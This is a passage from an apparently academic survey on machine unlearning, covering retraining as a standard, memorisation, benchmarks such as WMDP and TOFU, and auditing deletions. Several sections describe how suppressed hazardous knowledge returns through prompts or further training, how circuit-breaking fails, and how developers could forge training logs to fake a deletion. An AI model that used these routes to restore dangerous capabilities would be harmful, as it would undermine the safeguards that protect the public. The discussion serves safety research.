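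Otherwise, the scope of the unlearning depends on how far the algorithm's changes happen to spread. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which a model that unlearned the steps for theft could also lose the steps for making a bomb. They treat this as successfully unlearning a broader behaviour, responding harmfully. A developer who had meant to remove only advice about theft might see it as damage.

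They exclude general abilities from their definition. Their example is edge detection, which means finding the outlines of objects in an image. A network may learn this from many kinds of photograph, so no particular subset of the training data is the natural one to leave out.

The exclusion may cover more material than this example suggests. Triantafillou and colleagues say one of the main uses of unlearning is to remove dangerous knowledge and capabilities, including capabilities that could help someone develop cyberweapons. But a model's ability to find flaws in software probably comes partly from ordinary programming material. If F⁺ includes that material, the comparison model will be bad at programming, but it may still be able to find the flaws if F⁺ contains only texts about attacks.

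## The case for judging what the model can do

A developer who worries that a model can find flaws in software can test for that ability without working out which documents taught it. If the model still finds flaws after she has removed some of the data, the removal hasn't solved her problem.

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) define the goal of unlearning as a system that cannot express or use the forgotten information but otherwise keeps its abilities unchanged. Their definition does not mention a retrained model.

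The argument for treating this as a different goal from deletion comes largely from Bogen and colleagues, who distinguish removing data from suppressing outputs. They count both further training and filters that block a user's question or the model's answer as suppression, and they think suppression arguably has nothing to do with unlearning.

Controlling outputs often does not require removing data. In a 2019 case about search results, the European Union's highest court required Google to stop showing certain links to users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Removing data also often fails to control outputs, because much of what a model can produce does not appear in any one training example.

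### What deletion can reach

Bogen and colleagues distinguish three things that a developer might want a model to forget:

1. Observed information is data that the model processes during training, such as a sentence that gives Susan's phone number.
2. Latent information is absent from the training data, but the model can derive it. If one document mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model may be able to tell a user that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday.
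3. Higher-order concepts are complex combinations of the other two, such as Spiderman, Cubism or the ability to reason mathematically.

They admit that the line between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary. Observed information is much easier to separate from the other two, and it is the only kind that deletion can target directly. A developer can search a dataset for Susan's number and delete it before training, but can't search for the fact that Carlos will be in Philadelphia, because no document contains it. The developer could delete Susan's address, but the model would also lose a fact that nobody had complained about, and in a real dataset a dozen other documents might support the same inference.

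A certificate has the same limit, since its forget set is a list of training examples.

### Spiderman, Mickey Mouse and toxic molecules

Suppose a studio wants an image generator to stop drawing Spiderman. If the developer deletes every copyrighted picture of him she can find, the data may still include photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. If she also deletes everything to do with comic books, spiders, human figures and the colours red and blue, the model probably won't draw him, but it also won't be able to draw much else. Bogen and colleagues conclude that retraining is hard to use as a "gold standard" here, because someone first has to make a fairly arbitrary choice about what to leave out.

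They also give a real example, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse them. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, as if they had already been removed. But the data does include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse when a user types the name. A single picture shows that this can happen without the copyrighted images, though it does not show how often.

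The example also weakens an argument a company might make in court. The company could retrain its model without an artist's work, show that the new model still produces similar pictures, and claim that her work was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because copies of her work, or other people's pictures based on it, may remain in the training data.

In chemistry, the individual documents can all be harmless but together provide dangerous knowledge. A high school curriculum contains enough information to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. After deleting the few texts that discuss such molecules, the model might still be able to derive the formulas, and deleting high school chemistry would make it useless to students.

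Making a poison also takes more than its formula, and how much more help someone needs depends on what they already have. One person may already have a recipe and need someone to explain the difficult steps. Another may lack only the details of one ordinary reaction, which the model would give to anybody. In both cases the model's answers could look harmless on their own. This is a problem for any standard based on the model alone, including tests of what it can do. Bogen and colleagues do not claim that suppression would solve it.

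### Material supplied in the prompt

Through in-context learning, language models can use information that appears only in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this ability defeats unlearning as a way to control what a model will do.

Their main illustration is a model that has learned the concepts "cat", "big", "striped" and "gallops". It defines a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. The developer then removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still has "big" and "striped", which it needs for zebras, so a user can explain in a sentence what a tiger is and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "striped" as well, which would make the model worse at reasoning about zebras.

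In their next example, a developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data, and a user asks for a substance with certain properties under another name. If the model has learned enough general chemistry, it can work out a recipe. No unlearning method can remove material more thoroughly than never training on it, so the argument applies to exact unlearning too.

Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, but a later project tested part of their claim. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They used another model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well on these questions when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

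In that test the user already had the answer, because it was in the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model can find harmful text with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model probably adds little. The experiment did not test for cases like the bomb example, which are more worrying because the user supplies a description and gets back a recipe he did not have.

A listener might take three claims from an announcement of unlearning. In-context learning refutes the strongest, that nobody can get the model to answer questions about the subject. It does not affect the claim that the model carries no influence from the forget set, since a prompt does not change the weights, and Shumailov and colleagues expressly exclude unlearning for privacy from their argument. The third claim, that the model cannot answer questions about the subject without help from the prompt,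 may also still hold.

Certified unlearning does not guarantee the strongest claim, that a model can't answer correctly even with the deleted text in its prompt. Its bounds can even rule that claim out, because they hold for any test, including one that uses such a prompt. If most retrained models answer correctly when given the text, a certificate with a small epsilon means that most unlearned models do too.

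People often care about what a model can still do after unlearning. Someone who has had her records deleted may later paste them into a prompt and ask for a summary. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can still do this after approximate unlearning, which has no certificate. They trained two language models on invented biographies of authors, applied six unlearning methods to some of the biographies, and asked questions with the answers included in the prompt. On the smaller model, with 5% of the data to forget, performance fell by 15.5% to 100%. The method that otherwise best balanced forgetting and general ability did very badly, and in one example answered with the syllable "den" over and over.

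Peng and colleagues largely fixed this by also training the model to keep its original answers when the prompt contains the information. On the smaller model, the average score for three methods rose from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1, with little effect on forgetting. They compared the results with the original model rather than a retrained one. But a model that had never seen the biographies could presumably still read one in a prompt, so the unmodified methods had removed too much by the retraining standard.

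The same ability is therefore useful when the text is a person's own records and dangerous when it is a paper on making a virus more infectious. Removing training data does not remove the ability in either case.

### Measuring the ability

If a developer wants a model to be unable to help with weapons, the natural measurement is its score on a test of the relevant knowledge, wherever the model learned it. A common choice is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. The developer tries to lower this score towards the level of random guessing while keeping scores on unrelated subjects the same.

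How much a low score reveals about a model's knowledge depends on the test. Each WMDP question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gives 46% on the biology questions. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Then they tried to draw out hidden knowledge by putting 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt, by altering the model's internal activity, and by training it further.

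WMDP tests factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues say that it does not directly measure whether a model could help someone cause harm. Bogen and colleagues say that safety evaluations often do not test whether a model can reason about unlearned material that a user supplies in the prompt. Barez and colleagues consider simple scores useful for tracking progress across methods, but unsuitable where safety depends on the result. They want evaluators to attack the model in several ways, because an unlearning method that withstands one attack may fail against another.

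Such tests are still needed even when we can look inside the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured how much unlearning changes a model's internal structure. When the task was to forget a narrow set of fine-tuning examples, like the invented biographies, most runs left that structure almost unchanged. This could mean the method had correctly undone a small effect or had failed to remove a concept. The paper recommends checking the model's behaviour to tell which.

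### Who decides what is unwanted

Yoon and colleagues, who would not call this unlearning, also object that what counts as unwanted is a policy choice. Bogen and colleagues would agree, and see this as a reason to make the policy explicit. They want researchers to test each technique against the requirements of a particular law or policy, and expect regulators will often have to accept reasonable efforts instead of perfect results. They also point out that a deletion request can involve similar choices. If someone asks a company to remove pictures of her, it has to decide whether to include family photographs, or pictures of strangers with her in the background. Someone has to make these choices and list the files to remove before the retraining standard can be applied.

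### Knowledge with legitimate uses

Most of the knowledge behind a dangerous ability also has ordinary uses. Barez and colleagues make this a central objection to relying on unlearning for safety. After unlearning one method for making a chemical, a model may reconstruct that method from the harmless chemistry it retains, or find another. A developer who keeps removing knowledge until the model fails every test of the dangerous ability may also remove much of what doctors and security engineers use the model for.

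Bogen and colleagues accept this. They compare the hope for a model that can do everything except one forbidden thing to computer scientist Ed Felten's "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". A computer is useful because people can program it to do nearly anything, and nobody has found a reliable way to take out only the harmful programs.

One answer is to control who has the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could offer everyone a model trained without the dangerous material, and give trusted users a database that contains it. A biologist with access would then get the same help as before. This works because the filtered model can use what it reads in a prompt, an ability that Shumailov and colleagues see as a weakness. But it works only while the company runs the model itself, because once the weights are public, anyone can supply the missing documents.

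### Failing a test on purpose

A model that fails a test may still have the knowledge being tested. This may not matter to a company that runs its own model, if the suppression holds up against determined users. Even Yoon and colleagues agree that non-disclosure is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs. The remaining knowledge matters much more if the company publishes the weights, because other people can then remove the filters and retrain the model.

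Supporters of capability tests can reply that the tests should include further training. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models that had learned the dangerous biology and then gone through "circuit breaking", which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen material. The two kinds of model did about equally well on ordinary tests. The researchers then trained both on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their biological knowledge, while the filtered models did not improve. The filtered models were also much more resistant to 10,000 steps of training on the dangerous material itself.

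This is a good answer, but the tester still needs a comparison model. Any model will learn a subject with enough training, so the tester has to compare how quickly the unlearned model learns it with how quickly a model trained without the data does, as in the recovery test that Yoon and colleagues recommend.

Filtering and circuit breaking also fail in different situations. Circuit breaking stopped models from using a dangerous passage in the prompt, which filtering could not do, and models with both protections did best overall. But none of them withstood an attack that combined further training on the subject with a passage containing the answer.

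## When a retrained model still knows what was deleted

A certificate ties the unlearned model's score on a test to p, the chance that a retrained model passes the same test. The practical effect of a deletion therefore depends on p, which the certificate does not give. Researchers measure p by retraining models without some of their data and testing them on what was left out. Some do almost as well as the original models, and others do no better than guessing.

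### Splitting a score in two

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined what it means for a training procedure to memorise the label of a single example. If example i has input x and label y, its memorisation score is

mem(i) = Pr[A(D) predicts y for x] − Pr[A(D \ {i}) predicts y for x].

The first term is how often a model gets the example right after training on it, and the second is how often a model retrained without it does. Feldman treats a label as memorised if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. A cat photograph labelled "chair" scores close to 1, while an ordinary cat photograph labelled "cat" scores close to 0 because a model trained without it would still label it correctly.

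Moving the second term to the other side splits the original model's performance in two. The same split works for a whole forget set, if we average over the examples in F and retrain without all of them:

performance on F = performance of the retrained model on F + what training on F added.

Suppose a model scores 90% on a four-option quiz about F, a retrained model scores 78%, and guessing gives 25%. Training on F added 12 points, and a perfect deletion would remove only those. The other 53 points above guessing came from the retained data, so they would stay. A certificate with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001 would guarantee that the unlearned model's average score is between 75.7% and 80.1%.

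The second term of the split can't be calculated by adding up the memorisation scores of the examples in F. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains why. Suppose the training data contains two nearly identical photographs that are unlike anything else in it. Each has a low memorisation score, even if the original model memorised both, because a model retrained without one can still learn from the other. If a request names both photographs, the retrained model may well fail on them. The paper concludes that the score in effect measures whether a model can classify an example it has never seen. The score is therefore a doubtful measure of memorisation, but it measures what we need to know about a deletion, provided we remove everything in the request together.

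### Leverage in linear regression

Linear regression shows exactly why some deletions matter and others don't. It predicts a number, such as the price of a home, as a weighted sum of features. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive how its errors on a forget set change after retraining, for models with a penalty on large weights. For a single deleted point, their result is equivalent to

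error after deletion = error before deletion / (1 − h).

Here h is the point's leverage, the amount its prediction would rise if we raised its label by one unit and retrained on the full dataset.

To derive the formula, let e be the original model's error on the point (its prediction minus the original label) and e⁻ the retrained model's error. If we change the point's label to the retrained model's prediction and train on all the data, we get the retrained model again, because it already fits the new label perfectly and adding the point back doesn't change it. This training data differs from the original only in that one label, which has changed by e⁻, so the prediction changes by h × e⁻. Therefore e⁻ = e + h × e⁻, which rearranges to e⁻ = e / (1 − h).

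The mean of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 is the simplest case. Each number contributes a fifth of the mean, so its leverage is 0.2. The original model's error on the 11 is 10 − 11 = −1, and the formula gives an error of −1/(1 − 0.2) = −1.25 after deletion. This matches the retrained mean of 9.75, which is 1.25 below 11. For each of the 10s, the error is zero both before and after deletion.

Suppose a model predicts house prices in millions, with an error of 0.1 on each of two homes. One is an ordinary flat with many similar flats in the data, and its leverage is 0.02. The other is the only castle, with a leverage of 0.95. Retraining without the flat raises the error on it to 0.1/0.98 = 0.102, so the new model still prices it almost as well. Retraining without the castle raises the error on it to 0.1/0.05 = 2.0, although the two deletions are equally exact.

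If the data contained a second castle, identical to the first and with the same price, each would have a leverage of about 0.49. Deleting one would raise the error on it only from 0.1 to about 0.2, because the model could still learn a castle's price from the other. Deleting both would raise the error to 3.9. The two similar photographs posed the same problem. Zhao and colleagues handle it with a table of leverages for the whole forget set, which also records how much the deleted points overlap.

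In linear regression, a developer can calculate all this before retraining, using the original model's errors and the data. For neural networks, the formulas are only approximations that hold near the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues tried a rough version on a language model with about a billion parameters, to predict the deleted examples on which three unlearning methods would differ most from retraining. The rank correlation between the predicted and true orders was between 0.14 and 0.29, where 1 would be perfect, and for one method on one forget set the prediction was no better than chance. To find out what a retrained language model would still know, a developer will usually have to train one, or a smaller substitute.

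### Similar examples in the retained data

The most common reason for a high p is generalisation, where the retained data contains enough similar examples to teach the same thing. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, measured this for image classifiers. They deleted randomly chosen training images, retrained from scratch and tested the new model on the deleted images. The table gives averages over three runs with ResNet-18, a standard image network. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

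| Dataset | Guessing | Original model on a deleted 1% | Retrained model on a deleted 1% | Same retrained model on test images | Retrained model on a deleted half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100.0% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 100.0% | 75.2% | 75.3% | 65.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.5% | 100.0% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 49.4% |

On CIFAR-100, training on the deleted 1% of images had raised accuracy on them by about 25 points. Without that training, accuracy on them was still 74 points above guessing. When half the images were deleted, a model retrained on only 18,000 images still gave the right label, out of a hundred possible ones, to about two-thirds of the 22,500 deleted images.

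The retrained model's score on the deleted 1% is within about a point of its score on test images. This is because when the developer picks the forget set at random, the deleted images are like any other photographs of the same kind that the retrained model hasn't seen. Feldman proved a matching result, that the average memorisation score equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. So for a small random forget set, a developer can estimate p from the model's test accuracy, without retraining. Real deletion requests are rarely random, though, and the people who make them may be unusual in some way that makes their data harder to predict.

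Mirlach and colleagues used this reasoning to build an unlearning method that trains the model to treat deleted images like images of the same classes that were never in the training data. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy on the deleted 1% to 76.9%, close to the retrained model's 75.2%, but test accuracy fell from 75.5% to 69.2%. Another method in the same comparison, Bad Teacher, also came close, with 73.9% on the deleted images, but similar accuracy doesn't prove that the models match. A membership inference attack against Bad Teacher's model scored 29.8%, where 50% is guessing, and an attacker could reverse the ranking to score 70.2%. The method had made the model less confident about the deleted images than a model that had never seen them would be.

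If retrained models label 75% of the deleted images correctly on average, every image could have a three-in-four chance of a correct label, or the models could nearly always get the same three-quarters right and the rest wrong. On CIFAR-100, the memorisation scores in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* fall into two separate clusters, which suggests something closer to the second. In that case, a person who asks for deletion learns little from the average, because the result for her photograph depends on which cluster it is in.

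Feldman's explanation of why models memorise suggests where to look. Photographs of birds, for example, include common species in common poses and many rare combinations, each with only one or two examples. A model may be unable to label a rare kind correctly until it has seen one. A single example isn't enough to determine whether the kind is merely uncommon, and so likely to come up again, or so rare that it never will. The training procedure therefore has to memorise both sorts to avoid missing the useful ones.

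In one of Feldman's calculations, there are 50,000 kinds of input. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. If a model can label a kind only after seeing an example of it, deleting a random example and retraining leaves the model unable to label that kind about 17% of the time. In the other 83% of cases, the training set still contains another example of the kind.

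Deleting an example removes less when the training procedure cannot memorise it. If A is ε-differentially private, removing one example can change the chance of a correct prediction, or of a wrong one, by a factor of at most e^ε. Together, these two limits keep every memorisation score at or below (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.05 at ε = 0.1. Differential privacy also lowers accuracy, especially on rare kinds of example. Feldman cites results on the SVHN house-number dataset in which the same model reached 92.8% accuracy without privacy and 82.7% with it.

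### Text that survives in other copies

Labels are easier to guess than text. If a language model continues a passage exactly for dozens of words, most people would conclude that the passage was in its training data, because there are too many possible continuations for a chance match. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested that conclusion by retraining.

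Researchers trained language models of several sizes from scratch, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. They gave a model the first 25 tokens (words or parts of words) of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of the 50-token passages it had completed and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

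Liu and colleagues chose only passages that the original model completed, so the exact copies accounted for about 60 points of the score and the retained data for the other 40. Many of the surviving passages had near-duplicates in the data, and some shared shorter stretches with retained text. Others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model could continue without having seen the passage.

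Forty per cent is probably too high for text in general, because the passages a model can complete word for word tend to appear in many places. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set out to repeat the experiment with OLMo-2-1B, an openly documented language model, and found that many of the passages it could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. A licence appears at the top of thousands of files, sometimes with a different year or owner's name. If a developer deletes every exact copy of one version, other versions that differ by a few characters remain. A paragraph from the middle of a novel has fewer near-copies, unless the novel is famous enough for people to quote it.

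Liu and colleagues also tried broader filters, which removed not only exact copies but any stretch of 50 tokens that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the passages. After retraining, the share of passages that the model could still complete fell to about 1%. This is good evidence that surviving copies, rather than a general ability to guess text, explain most of the 40%. The result of an exact deletion therefore depends heavily on how the request defines a copy. If the novelist's request covers one file of her book, the retrained model may still be able to reproduce passages from another edition.

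A model fails the completion test if it gets a single token wrong, so a model that fails might still be able to explain the passage's content. The 1% therefore does not mean that the broader filters removed the information in the passages.

### Answers put together from pieces

The retained data may also contain the pieces of an answer that no single document states, as in Bogen and colleagues' example of Carlos's trip to Philadelphia.

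In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on data constructed so that no example shared a long run of tokens with a chosen target text. One of their strategies was to train on many shorter fragments of the target. Models trained this way completed six target texts, some exactly and others nearly so, although none was in the training data by the usual definition.

Nobody would produce such data by accident, since cutting a text into fragments requires having the whole text. Liu and colleagues take the main lesson to be that the way someone prepares a dataset can carry information about a text that no comparison of individual examples with the text will detect. For deletion, the experiment proves that a model can put scattered pieces back together during training, but it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary documents. The experiment also concerns wording,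 and working out a fact from two other facts is harder for a model, because it has to recognise that the two belong together when neither document links them.

Deleting a document can also remove more than the document said if the model combined it with others to draw a conclusion. Suppose one review of the novel mentions that the sister inherits the house, and another that the heir burns it down. A model trained on both might be able to answer that the sister burns down the house. If the first reviewer has her review deleted and nobody else mentions the inheritance, the retrained model loses that answer, although it was never in her review. If a dozen other reviews mention the inheritance, the model keeps the answer. A conclusion can therefore be lost through one deletion if any step depends on a single document, but it will survive most requests if the model can reach it in several ways.

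### Deletions that leave the model ignorant

Zhao and colleagues compared two kinds of deletion from a training set of 4,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They removed either 200 images at random or every image of one digit (between 350 and 490 images), then measured the loss on the deleted images for models close to the retrained one. The loss was 0.33 after the random deletion, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 72%, and about 4.4 after the deletion of a whole digit, which corresponds to about 1%. Guessing among ten digits would give 10%, so a model that had lost every 3, for example, did worse than guessing on 3s because it gave nearly all the probability to other digits.

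Their retraining started from the original model's weights instead of random ones. Any trace of the deleted images in those weights should have improved the model's performance on them, so its poor performance is probably not an artefact of the starting weights. The number of images deleted doesn't fully explain it either. When Mirlach and colleagues removed 22,500 images from CIFAR-100, more than half the training set, the retrained model still recognised most of them because many images from every class remained.

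However, zero accuracy on 3s shows only that the model can't name the class, not that it can't recognise what a 3 looks like. A network that has never had "3" as a correct answer learns not to give it. Its internal processing may still separate 3s from other digits perfectly well, since the strokes in a 3 also occur in 2s, 5s and 8s. A few labelled examples could then be enough to teach it the missing name.

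Some researchers rule out other sources by inventing the material to be forgotten. In TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues published in 2024, the forget set consists of questions and answers about fictitious authors, so neither the retained data nor the pretraining text can contain information about them. A model that never trained on an author can only guess, but its guesses may still beat chance, for instance if the author's name suggests a country of birth. This is one reason to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one instead of expecting a score of zero.

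That makes TOFU a clean experiment but a poor guide to what happens when someone deletes documents about the real world. With invented authors, removing the named examples removes the whole subject. A method that makes a model forget an invented author has therefore not been tested against the reviews that would exist for a real one.

O'Brien and colleagues studied something closer to a real subject. They trained models without text on dangerous biology, using a filter to decide which text belonged to the subject. These models are equivalent to models retrained after the whole subject was deleted. They seem to actually lack the knowledge, since further training on unrelated text did not improve their answers.

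A filter of this kind has to recognise content, because the same content can be worded in many ways. For example, O'Brien and colleagues prompted a language model to turn a scientific paper into a graduate lecture with all its technical terms, numbers and findings, or into a multiple-choice exam on details likely to be unique to that paper. The lecture could teach a model nearly everything in the paper while sharing few long runs of words with it. Liu and colleagues' broader filters would probably miss the lecture, and so would a deletion request that listed only the paper.

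When a fact is common, the filter also has to catch nearly every document that states it. If 10,000 documents state a fact and the filter catches 99% of them, the remaining hundred may well be enough for a model to learn it. In Goel and colleagues' white-pixel experiment, 150 undiscovered images were enough to leave a model as vulnerable as before, although learning a rule from marked images may need fewer examples than learning a fact from prose. Specialised knowledge is easier to remove by filtering, since few documents contain it and a model can seldom guess it. That may be why filtering worked for dangerous biology. The plot of a famous novel would be much harder to filter out.

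### Benchmarks with and without a retrained model

We need a retrained model's score to judge whether a low score is good, but some of the main benchmarks for language models do not include a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues compared how these benchmarks work.

TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. For each question, it calculates the probability each model assigns to the correct answer relative to some wrong ones, then uses a statistical test to compare the two models' distributions of these ratios. A method can therefore fail by forgetting too much. But Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers used TOFU's questions without the retrained model and counted any failure to reproduce the answers as success.

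MUSE, which Shi and colleagues published in 2025, uses a retrained model for some of its six criteria. To test for privacy leaks, it compares the results of membership inference attacks on the unlearned and retrained models. To test whether the unlearned model can still recite the deleted text or answer questions about it, MUSE measures how much the model's answers overlap with reference answers. It treats less overlap as better, without comparing the result with the retrained model's. Because MUSE supplies the retrained model, readers can make that comparison themselves and see when a method has pushed the overlap below the retrained model's level.

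WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous subjects, has no retrained model for comparison. One would be hard to make, because the questions test a subject and don't come with a list of training examples to leave out. In the split at the beginning of this section, a WMDP score gives only the total. If the score stays at 60% after a developer deletes 1,000 papers, the deletion may have worked perfectly, because the model could have learned the same material from textbooks. If it falls to 25%, the developer may have removed far more than the papers' influence. Yoon and colleagues therefore describe WMDP as a measure of how well a method suppresses a capability. They say much the same of RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge that tests many ways of drawing out an answer but also lacks a retrained model.

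WMDP suits a developer who wants the model to fail questions on the subject, regardless of why it fails. Its results can neither confirm nor refute an unlearning certificate.

### Conditions for ignorance

In the experiments above, the size of the forget set is a bad predictor of what the retrained model will know. What is left in the retained data predicts it much better. A retrained model will probably fail a test on deleted material if:

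1. no retained document gives the answer, in any wording;
2. the answer does not follow from a common pattern, or from facts that the retained documents state separately;
3. nothing outside the retraining supplies it, such as a pre-trained model that the developer keeps or a passage in the prompt.

TOFU meets the first and third conditions by design and mostly meets the second. Filtering out a specialised subject can nearly meet the first two. Deleting random images from a collection fails the second condition for most images. Deleting exact copies of a software licence fails the first.

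The model may not learn an answer even if a retained document gives it, because the training procedure may need several copies, as in the example of the 20 shards. A differentially private procedure may also fail to learn a fact that only one document states.

Under these conditions, a retrained model may be able to answer some questions about a deleted book but not others. After the novelist has her book deleted, the model can probably still summarise the plot. It may be able to recite the first sentence if people often quote it, but not a sentence from the middle of chapter nine. If a minor character's birthday is mentioned only in the book, the model can only guess it. Even without a source, it might correctly guess that the detective solves the murder, because detectives in novels usually do.

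A single score for "knowledge of the book" would average over all of these. Nine out of ten retrained models pass the quiz, but nearly all of them could fail if the plot questions were replaced with questions about birthdays. The certificate, its epsilon and the deletion would be the same.

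## What an auditor can check, and what a certificate supports

An auditor cannot establish from a model's weights alone that the developer deleted anything. Suppose a developer says it has deleted the novelist's book and gives an auditor the new model's weights. The auditor can ask the model about the plot, but if it answers correctly, it may have learned the plot from reviews, and if it refuses to answer, the developer may only have suppressed its output.

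### Two histories for the same weights

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that deletion is a property of the procedure that produced a model. They start from the fact that each training step averages the gradients of the examples in a small batch, and two different batches can have the same average.

Suppose a program estimates the mean of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 by repeatedly drawing two of the numbers and moving its estimate part of the way towards their average. A step on 9 and 11 has the same effect as a step on two 10s. If the program only ever drew the 11 together with the 9, the developer can replace each of those pairs in the training log with two 10s. The new log leads to the same final estimate without using the 11, so nobody can tell from the estimate alone which log is the true one.

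Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that its error can be made arbitrarily small if the batches are large enough and the two datasets are random samples from the same source. This is because the average gradient of a very large batch is close to the average for the whole source, whichever examples are in the batch. Real batches have a limited size, so the theorem does not guarantee a good forgery for any particular training run.

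Under this argument, a model also counts as obtainable from a dataset if some sequence of batches leads to it, however unlikely that sequence is under honest random sampling. Cao and Yang's test of completeness was permissive in the same way. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer could "unlearn" without modifying the model at all, and that the usual definition of approximate unlearning is therefore incorrect. Their argument works against definitions that only require the new weights to be close to some retrained model's weights, but it does not refute the epsilon-delta guarantee, which compares how probable models are. If honest sampling would produce a sequence of batches only once in a trillion runs, that sequence makes a model possible but hardly changes its probability. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods have rigorous guarantees, but want an auditor to verify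 that the developer really used the certified algorithm.

The guarantee leads to the same requirement. When epsilon is small, unlearning and retraining produce nearly the same distribution of models, so an auditor cannot tell from the weights which one the developer did. After differentially private training, a valid deletion may not require the developer to change the weights at all, in which case the files from before and after the deletion are identical.

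Weights can still provide evidence against a claim of deletion. If the model recites a page of chapter nine that appears in no retained document, the auditor has good reason to doubt the developer.

### Checking a training log

An auditor could ask for the log of the retraining. In a scheme called proof of learning, the developer records the batches, the settings and regular checkpoints, and a verifier repeats some of the steps to check whether they lead to the next checkpoint. The scheme was meant to expose people who steal a model, since they have only the final weights and would have to invent a whole training history. But a developer who wants to fake a deletion already has a genuine log and only needs to alter the steps that used the forget set.

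The verifier has to tolerate small differences because computers round the results of additions. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and software often chooses whichever order runs fastest at the time. A forged batch can therefore pass the check if it comes close enough to the original.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) examines whether existing forgeries come close enough.

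They measured ordinary rounding differences for several kinds of network on tables, images and text, then compared them with the errors that published forging methods leave. Those methods search the retained data for the batch whose effect is closest to the original batch's. Their errors were often several orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences, so a verifier who sets a sensible tolerance would catch the forgeries.

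Baluta and colleagues had earlier argued for allowing no error, and proved that existing methods cannot forge a step perfectly. Suliman and colleagues reply that zero tolerance is often impossible unless the verifier has the original hardware and software. They also looked for perfect forgeries by solving equations for the contents of a replacement batch. For simple networks, the equations may have infinitely many solutions, but nearly all of them may be invalid images, such as ones with brightness values outside the permitted range. They conjecture that finding a valid solution is computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) also finds basic limits on forging, with a theory that depends less on rounding errors.

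These results make a forged step easier to recognise once the auditor repeats it, but she still has to find it. If training took 100,000 steps and used the deleted document in only one of them, a check of 1,000 random steps has a 1% chance of including that step. Repeating every step takes as much computation as training the model again. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, one checkpoint also takes 14 gigabytes of storage, so saving one for every step would take 1.4 petabytes. With fewer checkpoints, the auditor has to repeat longer stretches of training, over which rounding differences can grow.

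### Proving the computation

Thudi and colleagues suggest using verifiable computation. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince an auditor that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the retained data, a short code that it cannot later match to different data. It then trains the model and produces a proof that the final weights result from applying the stated training rule to the committed data. Checking the proof can take far less work than repeating the training. But producing it takes many times more work than the training, a serious obstacle for large models, because the developer has to translate every arithmetic operation into a form that the proof system can handle.

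A correct proof also does not rule out one kind of forgery. The developer could train on the retained data but choose each batch so that its gradient imitates that of a batch containing deleted examples. Every training step would be genuine, but the choice of batches would preserve much of the deleted examples' effect. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning, therefore treats forging as a separate attack. In its formal game, the attacker wins by finding a batch without deleted examples whose gradient is close enough to that of a batch containing some. One natural defence is to prevent the developer from choosing the batches, for example by having the auditor supply the random seed used to select them.

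For certified unlearning, the auditor has more to check than the training steps:

- the mathematical proof is correct, and its assumptions hold for this model;
- the software adds the right amount of noise, and the noise is really random;
- the developer ran the software on the right forget set and retained data;
- the model that the company now offers is the one that came out.

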